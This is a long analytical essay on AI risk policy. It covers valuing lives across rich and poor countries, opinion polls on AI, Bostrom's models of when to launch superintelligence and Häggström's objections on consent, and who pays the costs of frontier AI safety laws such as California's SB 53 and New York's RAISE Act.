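Experts can try to estimate how large the risk is and how well safety spending works, but they have no special authority on how much weight to give future generations. Changing that weight alone moves the corrected recommendation from nothing to 5% of GDP.

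### Lives in poorer countries

Earlier examples used an American value, $10 million, for everyone's loss in a catastrophe. People with less money usually pay less for safety, as they do for clean air, so a calculation based on what people would pay would use lower values in poorer countries.

How much lower depends again on γ. If the value of a life fell in proportion to consumption, people everywhere would give up the same share of their income for the same cut in risk. If γ is 2, the value falls faster than consumption. The average American values a year of life at six years' consumption, or $240,000. Someone who consumes half as much values it at two and a half years of their own consumption, or $50,000, which is almost four-fifths less.

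Suppose the world consists of one rich person, whose value of a statistical life is $10 million, and four poor people, whose value is $1 million each. A precaution cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and costs $15,000 in total. It is worth $10,000 to the rich person and $1,000 to each of the others. The total benefit is $14,000, so the precaution fails a cost-benefit test. If an official used $10 million for everyone, the benefit would be $50,000 and the precaution would pass.

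There is a respectable argument for using the lower values when poor people have to pay for their own protection. If each of the five paid $3,000, the four poor people would pay three times what the precaution was worth to them, and they might have to go without food or medicine they needed more. An official who insisted on valuing their lives at $10 million would make them worse off by their own standards.

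That argument doesn't work if the rich person pays. The poor people then get the extra safety free, and the only reason to count their survival at a tenth of the rich person's is that they have less money to offer for it, not that they mind dying less.

Economists sometimes deal with this by giving more weight to a dollar that a poor person gains or loses. If γ is 2 and the four poor people each consume a tenth as much as the rich person, a dollar matters 100 times as much to each of them. With these weights, the precaution is a bad idea if everyone pays $3,000 and a good idea if the rich person pays the whole $15,000, even though its effect on the risk of extinction is the same in both cases.

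So it seems acceptable to use lower values to decide what people in poorer countries should have to pay, but not to decide how much their survival counts. For most dangers, an official could keep these uses separate, for example by letting each country set its own road safety standard. But everyone gets the same level of safety from extinction, so somebody has to combine rich and poor people's interests into one figure. An agency that added up dollars would give the rich much more influence over that figure.

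### What the polls measure

Jones's models predict what people would accept if they followed his formulas. Surveys ask actual people, but they mostly ask about something else.

Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and would accept 15% for the cures she hopes AI will find. A banker thinks the chance is 1% and would accept only 0.1%. The nurse is far more worried, but she wants AI development to continue and the banker doesn't. If experts proved that the risk was 1%, the nurse would worry less, but neither of them would change their mind about what to do. Anyone who used a poll about concern over AI to infer whether they wanted it to continue would get both of their positions wrong.

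In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five good American surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them, although the numbers shifted with the wording. Many people chose a middle answer when one was offered.

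It is harder to say what the rest of the world thinks. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found more concern than excitement in a Pew survey of 25 countries. According to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, which reports on the same survey, no more than 30% of adults in any country were mainly excited. But Gallup got a much more positive result in 2026. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries covered. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that worry was high in Western countries.

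Pew and Gallup asked different questions in different sets of countries, so both results could be true. Someone may feel positive about AI overall and still be uneasy about how quickly it is entering daily life. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study, handles this better by measuring perceived benefits and perceived risks separately, since a person can believe that both are large.

Many people also have little information about AI. Roughly half of adults in rich countries such as Japan, Germany and France told Pew in 2025 that they had heard a lot about AI, but only 14% and 12% said so in two poorer countries. Under Jones's model, people in those two countries would be the most willing to take risks.

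Americans differ by sex, education and age on how important it is for their country to lead the world in AI. In another report on its June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of men but only 36% of women thought it very or extremely important, as did 50% of people with a bachelor's degree and 39% of people without one. Americans over 65 were more than twice as likely to think so as those under 30. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* reports that young adults were more negative about AI's effects over the next twenty years, while older adults were more often unsure. These divisions don't simply separate optimists from pessimists, because someone who wants America to lead may be eager for AI's benefits or may be afraid of what happens if China leads instead.

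Opinions are also changing quickly. Xinhua reports that 65% of Australians told the Lowy Institute, a think tank, that AI's potential risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Australians might now think a catastrophe is more likely, expect less from AI, or be less willing to take chances, but we can't tell which from this question.

Estimates of the risk itself vary widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event how likely AI was to end or permanently disempower humanity. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who go to such events are not typical. When other researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%.

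### Choosing between safety and innovation

Making people choose is a better way to learn what they would give up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred from each pair.

Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, had either governments or technology companies write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg combined these three features at random so they could calculate how much each one affected people's choices.

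The aim mattered most. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, but the effect varied a great deal between countries:

| Country | Increase in the chance of choosing a proposal if it aimed at safety (percentage points) | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5.5 |
| Germany | 21 | 5.3 |
| United States | 17 | 5.4 |
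| South Africa | 14 | 5.1 |
| Brazil | 9 | 5.3 |
| India | 3 | 4.8 |
| China | 1 | 5.6 |

The effects in India and China were small enough to be due to chance. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but showed the weakest preference for safety, so people who want AI regulated do not necessarily want a slower or more cautious approach.

The three richest countries had the strongest preference for safety, which is consistent with Jones, but South Africa was not far behind them, and China was well behind Brazil, which is in the same World Bank income group. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. They may be just as cautious as Germans about the dangers they believe in, but believe in fewer of them. In the whole sample, people who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety, as one would expect even if everyone had the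 same risk tolerance.

Comparing people by social position gives a different result. Lundgren and Tallberg defined the elite as people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job. The effect of a safety aim was 8.5 percentage points weaker among them than among people with none of these advantages. In Jones's model, richer people are more cautious unless they also expect a larger share of the benefits, which members of an elite might well do.

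The mix of countries in the elite group may instead explain this result. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese, but only about 13% of the American, British and German samples. The elite group may therefore contain many people from India and China, the two countries where hardly anyone's choices depended on safety.

Agreement that AI needs regulation rose with age, education and income. People over 65 scored 0.6 points higher than people under 35 on the seven-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for other differences, and high earners scored 0.6 points higher than low earners. Men and women hardly differed.

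The experiment comes closer to measuring risk tolerance than the polls do, but its proposals were about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not about extinction. Respondents also didn't have to give up a year of economic growth or a new cancer drug to choose safety, and some might have chosen differently if they had. They could choose between governments and technology companies, but not an independent expert agency. People slightly preferred governments overall, though Brazilians leaned towards companies.

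### Whether preferences are settled enough

Paul Tucker would allow an independent agency only where the public has broadly settled preferences about its purpose. If the purpose is simply to make AI safer, frontier AI comes reasonably close to meeting this condition. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was above the midpoint of the scale in all seven countries surveyed, and in five of them people clearly preferred safety to innovation. Opinion about AI is changing, but in Australia, at least, people are becoming more concerned.

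Disagreement about the size of the risk is not in itself a reason against delegation. If everyone would accept a yearly risk of 1% and disagreed only about whether AI exceeded it, experts would be the right people to ask.

But that would require most people to tolerate similar levels of risk, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that. In Jones's model, people who agree on every fact would still run AI for anywhere from 2.4 to 40 years. The risk they should accept also depends on how governments share AI's profits and whether AI lengthens lives, so even settled preferences might change. To measure people's risk tolerance, a pollster would have to state both the risk and the benefit, for example by asking whether they would accept a 2% chance of extinction for an AI that doubled their income, or for one that doubled their remaining years of life.

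AI developers have not always consulted others about how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero for how it set its risk tolerance. It found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or asked regulators what level of risk would be acceptable.

A legislature could therefore create an agency to make AI safer and fairly claim that most citizens wanted one. But if the agency then had to choose between a yearly risk of 4% and one of 0.8%, it could not use these surveys to learn which the public would choose, because the pollsters did not ask.

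## Who gains and who loses when advanced AI is delayed

Extinction would kill everyone, but waiting for safer AI harms some people much more than others. If an AI that can cure heart disease is ten years away, a healthy student will very probably live to see it, but a man who already has advanced heart disease probably won't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of his career arguing that humanity should do more to avoid extinction. In 2026 he tried to work out what people alive today could lose if humanity waits too long.

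### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation stands for building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The patient might die in surgery. Without it, his risk of dying on any one day is small, but the disease will eventually kill him. He might do well to wait a little if a better surgeon is on the way. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use, because humanity has no safe option, since about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

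Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing if it doesn't kill everyone. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, for another paper.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

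(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97.1%.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times 40 years. If success raised people's remaining years from 40 to only 60, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 66.7%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, since the model leaves out fairness and much else. He had picked a life expectancy of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to answer opponents of AI who implied that even a much smaller risk would shorten people's lives on average. He is right on that narrow point if the medicine works.

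### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation. In Bostrom's second model, safety researchers make the launch less dangerous every year, but some people die before it happens. Let h be a person's yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40) and k the same chance afterwards (1/1,400). Let p be the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which that risk falls. The wait that gives people the longest lives on average is

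(1/r) × ln[p(h + r) / (h − k)]

or no wait at all if this comes out negative.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year (r ≈ 0.105), the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. As safety progress gets faster, the best wait first lengthens and then shortens. With a starting risk of 20%, people should launch at once if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting reduces it so little. They should wait 2.6 years if it falls by 50% a year, but less than ten months if it falls by 99%, because by then safety research has removed most of the risk.

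Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another:

| Assumptions | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each year counts about 3% less than the year before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Also, people dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

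Discounting later years favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. If life would be better after launch, that is a reason to hurry. Risk aversion also favours waiting. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. He uses a fairly mild degree of risk aversion, taken from health economics. Someone with that degree of risk aversion would accept the coin flip if winning multiplied the value of her remaining life by about 2.6.

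Even this risk-averse person launches while the danger is still high. In the last row of the table, the chance that the launch kills everyone is about 18% in the first case and 21% in the second.

Bostrom's practical advice is to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice comes from a third model, in which safety progress speeds up once a system is ready for launch, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the second stage. If the system would normally take five years to build, it is best to build it right away and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

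The advice to hurry depends heavily on that burst of progress, and Bostrom assumed its size rather than measuring it. It also depends on developers stopping when they reach the harbour, even with competitors close behind them. He acknowledges that a pause could go wrong in many other ways, such as coming too early to be useful, pushing the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or becoming a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

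### Three people and one risk

The models so far describe an average person. To see how people's interests differ, take someone who cares only about reaching the world after a successful launch, and ignore the value of the years she lives before it. The risk P starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year, so that after t years it is 0.2e^(−0.1t). Her chance of reaching the new world is

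e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

The first part is the chance that she is still alive at the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting a little longer improves her chance as long as

0.1P / (1 − P) > h

The left side starts at 0.1 × 0.2/0.8, or 2.5%, so anyone whose yearly chance of death is higher than that wants the launch now. Someone whose chance is 1% should wait until P has fallen to one in eleven, which takes about eight years.

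In a rich country, the people in this table would be roughly a healthy thirty-year-old, someone of about sixty, and someone in their late eighties:

| Yearly chance of death | Best wait | Chance of reaching the new world: launch now | After 8 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 80% | 84% | 73% |
| 10% | None | 80% | 41% | 5% |

(The thirty-year-old's best wait would really be somewhat shorter, since her chance of death will rise as she ages.)

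All three people would die in the catastrophe, and they agree on how likely it is and how quickly researchers can make it less likely. Yet their preferred launch dates are thirty years apart. Even a one-year delay cuts the oldest person's chance from 80% to 74%, so no delay, however short, is a Pareto improvement.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in Bostrom's eight-month figure. He gives his average person a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is the threshold at which waiting stops being worthwhile. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. Forty years may be the right average for the time people have left, but most of today's population will die decades from now rather than at a steady rate starting today.

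In the example, the best wait for someone with a 0.8% annual risk of death is about ten years. It is slightly shorter for today's population as a whole, whose death rate will rise as it ages. If the launch happened now, 6.4 billion people alive today would reach the new world on average. If it happened in ten years, about 620 million people would die first at the current death rate, but the risk of catastrophe would have fallen to 7.4%, and 6.8 billion would reach the new world on average. The total gains from the delay exceed the total losses, but each of the 620 million would have had an 80% chance of reaching the new world if the launch had happened now.

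### Extra weight for the worst off

Bostrom similarly writes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. They have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them will not live to see a later, safer launch.

Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. Suppose nine people have a 0.5% yearly chance of death and a tenth person, who is ill, has a 10% chance. With the same risk as before, the best wait for the group is between eight and nine years if everyone counts equally. If the ill person counts three times as much as each of the others, it is zero. An expert could calculate either answer, but expertise in medicine or computer science doesn't settle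 whether the right weight is one or three.

Bostrom thinks poor people have fewer years left to wait, on average, than rich people do. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their shorter life expectancy outweighs this.

It is also debatable who counts as badly off when life is at stake. Bostrom rejects the view that an old woman is fortunate because she has already had eighty years. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at thirty, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to fifty. He doesn't think the ten-year-old has a stronger claim merely because he has lived less so far.

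The "full cup" view, that a life is complete at about seventy, is the most damaging to Bostrom's conclusion. On this view, dying before seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. A successful launch is then worth less, although it still offers the hope of a much better life. The old have little to lose from a launch because they have already had a full life, while the young could lose most of a normal one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore means favoring the young, which makes the best launch date significantly later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which a successful launch would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence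 that old people value their lives, but the researchers did not ask the patients whether they would risk everyone else's lives.

Bostrom describes what would be in people's own interest, which may differ from what they say they want. People disagree about how large the risk is, some hope for profit or glory, and some misjudge their interests. An old person may also prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. Surveys comparing older and younger people's attitudes to AI therefore can't easily confirm or refute his claim.

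He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because young people also have parents and grandparents they want to save. In the three-person example, it takes a lot of concern to change someone's mind. The person with a 10% yearly chance of death would still want an immediate launch if she cared about three young grandchildren as much as herself. With a fourth, she would choose to wait a few years.

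Bostrom mentions a problem that applies to expert agencies, which is that waiting may always suit the people who control the launch if they are never very old or very sick. By the time the agreed date arrives, other healthy people may have replaced them and may have their own reasons to wait. But he thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if it comes from technocrats than if it comes from a mass movement against AI. Experts may therefore be better at ending a pause, but they may still end it too late for the people who needed it to be short.

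### Who agreed to the gamble

The surgery analogy leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse to risk his own life, but whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would have said no.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes this objection in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has started to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver does ask first. Häggström complains that AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

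Suppose, though, that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side. She may want the driver to jump, while her friends would rather wait for the bridge to close. Either choice endangers someone who hasn't agreed to it. If Bostrom is right about the medicine, an AI regulator is in the same position.

Häggström recognises that requiring everyone's consent would not work because, as he notes following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, it would give every person a veto and so prohibit almost any project that affects many people. He asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later essay on Bostrom's paper, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He considers Bostrom's silence about consent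 shockingly elitist.

A vote would make the decision more legitimate, but somebody would still lose. In the three-person example, the majority would choose to wait eight years, which would halve the oldest person's chance. Häggström's rule also needs a justification for requiring majority agreement to a launch but no agreement to a delay.

One of Bostrom's readers argued that delaying a cure withholds a benefit but doesn't do harm. A cancer patient can sue the factory that caused her illness, but not a scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure. Another reader replied that a government that bans the research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The comparison partly fits, because a ban is an act rather than a failure to act. But a government may justifiably stop an operation that could kill people in the next ward. Imposing a risk of extinction seems to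 require more consent than imposing a delay, though that doesn't make the delay harmless.

Accepting the risk of one AI release may also lead to far more risk than anyone meant to accept. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter," the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If companies treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. A voter who approved one release at that risk would not necessarily approve the series.

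Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people would live, rather than what they want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. An official who overrode them on the grounds that they were confused about their true interests would be a paternalist. Häggström doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects it when it could kill everyone.

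Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Jan Kulveit. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but it might be one part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately. He added that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and an analysis of the options can help him decide. Häggström had anticipated this defence. He called the paper's statement of its limits a deniability clause, because Bostrom could use it to disown the recommendations his calculations seem to support. He also wrote that the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gave him nightmares. That is a fair worry about how people will use the paper, but it doesn't refute the calculation. Still, Bostrom's reply means that nobody can use the calculation alone to justify a launch.

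Another reader objected that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, if the remaining 3% go on to live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option. Bostrom replied that he never meant a rise in life expectancy to be enough to justify a launch. He also thought there might be a moral difference between going out to kill people and allowing technology to progress, and pointed out that the second option would leave some people with vastly more than others. But the reader had noted that the first option is worse in one respect, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

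### Treatments that reach only some people

Every calculation so far assumes that a successful launch helps everyone. One of Bostrom's readers suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get to live for 1,400 years. That would raise the average remaining lifespan worldwide by about four and a half hours.

Less extreme cases also matter. Let a be a person's chance of getting the new treatments if the launch succeeds, and suppose she otherwise lives for 40 more years as before. A launch raises her life expectancy if

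(1 − x) × [1,400a + 40(1 − a)] > 40

If she is certain to get the treatments, she gains at any risk of catastrophe below 97%. That threshold falls to 77% if her chance of getting them is 10%, to 25% if it is 1%, and to 3% if it is 0.1%. If she has no chance of getting them, she should accept no risk.

Launching advanced AI can raise average life expectancy while lowering it for most people. Suppose a tenth of humanity will get the treatments, everybody knows who they are, and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. A launch would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 88, but lower it from 40 to 20 for the other nine-tenths.

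The poor should prefer an earlier launch only if they can expect a reasonable share of the benefits, just as Jones's poorer citizens had reason to accept more risk only if enough of the growth reached them. If governments credibly guaranteed treatment to everyone, many poor patients would lose more from a delay. Bostrom acknowledges that the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others and that developers might gain a disproportionate share of the profits, but he puts these questions outside the scope of his paper. Some readers feared an outcome worse than death, in which a few people control superintelligence and everyone else lives in permanent servitude. A poor person who considers that likely has good reason to want a delay, even if she is ill.

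### People who do not exist yet

Future generations may have the largest stake in the decision, and they can't vote on it or consent to it. In the three-person example, humanity's future is like a fourth person who never gets heart disease. Its yearly chance of death is the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, permanently ends civilisation. If that chance is 0.1%, the best wait is 30 years, the same as for the healthy thirty-year-old. If it is 0.01%, the best wait is 53 years. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even a very long delay that made extinction less likely could be worthwhile.

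Even a little concern for future people changes his new results. One reader rebuilt the timing model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% extinction risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to eleven years. People alive today would still expect to live another 1,008 years on average, instead of 1,120, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

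Philosophers disagree about whether people who may never exist have any claim on us. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a woman called Eve, who would have sixty happy years. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists and so has no complaint. On the person-affecting view, her happiness therefore doesn't create a duty to press the button, though Pummer adds that the view doesn't simply ignore the welfare of merely possible people.

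The opposite intuition, that a choice can be worse without being worse for anyone, is also strong. In Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, a woman called Clare can conceive a child now who will have a disease and live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, the first child has no complaint, because he would otherwise never have existed. If most people are right about Clare, extinction might also be worse than its effects on the living suggest. The case isn't decisive, because Clare will have one child either way, while extinction would mean no more children.

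In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott describes why people have conflicting intuitions about creating future lives. A future life could contain joy, knowledge and love, everything that makes our own lives worth having, yet declining to create it seems to have no victim.

Extinction can matter more than ordinary death even to someone who cares only about people she knows. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how the two risks affect people's patience, offers one reason. It treats having children as a partial hedge against one's own death, whereas nobody can hedge against extinction. A grandmother who dies while waiting for advanced AI may take comfort in knowing that her family will live on. Bostrom's basic model counts her death as the same loss whether she dies in hospital or in a catastrophe.

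It isn't clear that voters would speak up for future people. One of Bostrom's readers cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Other readers were sure that most people care a great deal about the future of humanity. A legislature that creates an AI agency will in effect choose whether to favor present or future people. An agency told to make extinction as unlikely as possible would wait for decades, as future generations might wish, while one told to save as many of today's citizens as possible would launch advanced AI much sooner.

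### Other ways to save the patient

Delaying advanced AI would harm fewer people if medical treatments could be developed without it. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would be a reason to wait much longer. He estimates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90%, a 50-year delay to make AI safer would result in fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would today. Several readers objected that he never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was, although he had modelled safety progress in detail. Bostrom replied that research on ageing had been slow so far, and that less advanced AI might speed it up.

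Who gains and who loses depends partly on what a government delays. The man with heart disease might still get his treatment if the government holds back only the most capable general systems and lets medical researchers use everything else, but he probably won't if it limits all large AI models. Bostrom doubts that even nearly superintelligent systems would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Treatments that a superintelligence discovered could be just as slow to reach patients, which would weaken Bostrom's case for hurrying.

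Some readers dispute how much anyone loses by waiting, because they hope for other cures, expect the rich to keep the treatments for themselves, or say that most people don't want to live for centuries. If they are right, a long delay might have few losers. The objections about consent and future generations can be correct even if millions of patients lose their only chance of a cure. Häggström thinks the prospects for radically longer lives look excellent if someone builds a superintelligence that shares human values. He still wants to wait, because he doesn't think the patients' chance of a cure justifies risking everyone else's lives without their consent.

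## Who bears the cost of AI safety rules

A long delay does the most harm to patients who die waiting for a treatment. But many AI safety rules cause little or no delay. They require a company to document its work, run a test or ask for permission, and the company pays for this first. It may then pass the expense on to customers through higher prices or to investors through lower profits, while a competitor that escapes the rule gains an advantage without spending anything.

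Who ends up paying depends on the measure:

| Precaution | Who pays | Who is safer | Who gains an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and tests | Developers, and their customers if prices rise | People everywhere, if the tests find something | Companies that already have safety staff, or that are just small enough to be exempt |
| Computing-power thresholds | Developers of models above the line | People everywhere, if the dangerous models are above the line | Developers efficient enough to stay below it |
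| Licences | Applicants, especially new ones, and people waiting for their products | People everywhere | Companies that already have a licence |
| Limits on open-weight models | People and small firms that would have run the models cheaply | Anyone whom misuse would hurt | Sellers of closed models |
| Export controls | Chip makers that lose sales, and buyers in excluded countries | Mainly the country that imposes them | Developers who can still buy the chips |
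| General pause | Everyone waiting for better AI, and investors | Everyone, if researchers use the time well | Leaders or followers, depending on the design |

### Reports and tests

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) creates two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a short notice when releasing it, with details such as its languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million the year before, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

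Complying with safety rules probably costs little by the industry's standards, though good estimates for frontier developers are scarce. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with its draft AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4%. But that estimate was for ordinary products, such as software that sorts job applications. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model.

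Some arithmetic supports him. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A safety department of 500 people at $400,000 each would add $200 million a year, or about half a percent of that spending at an annual rate.

Outsiders benefit from AI safety rules without paying for them. If a tester in San Francisco discovers that a model would help someone make a virus, and the company fixes the model, a farmer in Bolivia is safer too.

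New York's version, the RAISE Act, also charges large developers for the cost of supervising them. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they must file a statement of who owns them and pay "pro rata shares" of the regulator's costs from 1 January 2027. The section doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the regulator spends $10 million a year and supervises two companies, one with revenue of $50 billion and the other with $600 million. If they split the bill equally, each pays $5 million, which is 0.01% of the larger company's revenue and 0.83% of the smaller one's. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the smaller company owes only about $119,000. An official in the state's Department of Financial Services has to pick the formula, so even this modest law leaves a small distributive choice to an unelected body.

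### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Some AI safety costs are fixed, meaning they don't shrink with the size of the business. Checking whether a model can help design a virus takes biologists, whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. If the smallest workable safety programme costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a company with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. This gives large companies a reason to accept strict rules, or even ask for them, since rules they can easily afford may put a smaller competitor out of business.

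Belfield thought this a minor problem because only a few companies, perhaps five or ten, could afford to train frontier models. A company that can spend a billion dollars on training can also afford the paperwork. That seems right as long as dangerous models remain that expensive to train.

Legislators have not relied on it entirely. The current rules are:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
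|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which the rules apply | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, for models presumed to pose "systemic risk" |
| Revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | No revenue threshold |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |

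The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act largely using the wording of California's law. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The $500 million threshold protects most start-ups from the expensive duties. But revenue measures how much a company can pay, and is a weak guide to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would have only the lighter duties, even if it had built the most capable model in the world. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, in which case the state might need another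 law.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives a small company whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations the same basic duties as Google, although it calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply. This gives Europeans more protection from a start-up's dangerous model, but it also imposes compliance costs on European start-ups.

A sharp threshold also means that a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on all the heavier duties at once. If those duties cost $5 million a year, they would hardly deter any company from growing, but the effect could be larger if legislators add to them. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor to the law that would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources AI companies use.

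Existing disclosure laws probably give incumbents little advantage. Axios's warning that startups would struggle with a complicated certification process is a stronger argument against licences than against these laws.

### Which models fall above the line

A threshold based on computing power works only to the extent that computing power tracks danger. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, which the California and New York definitions also count. Another commenter there thought that Anthropic's largest models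 might still be above the threshold.

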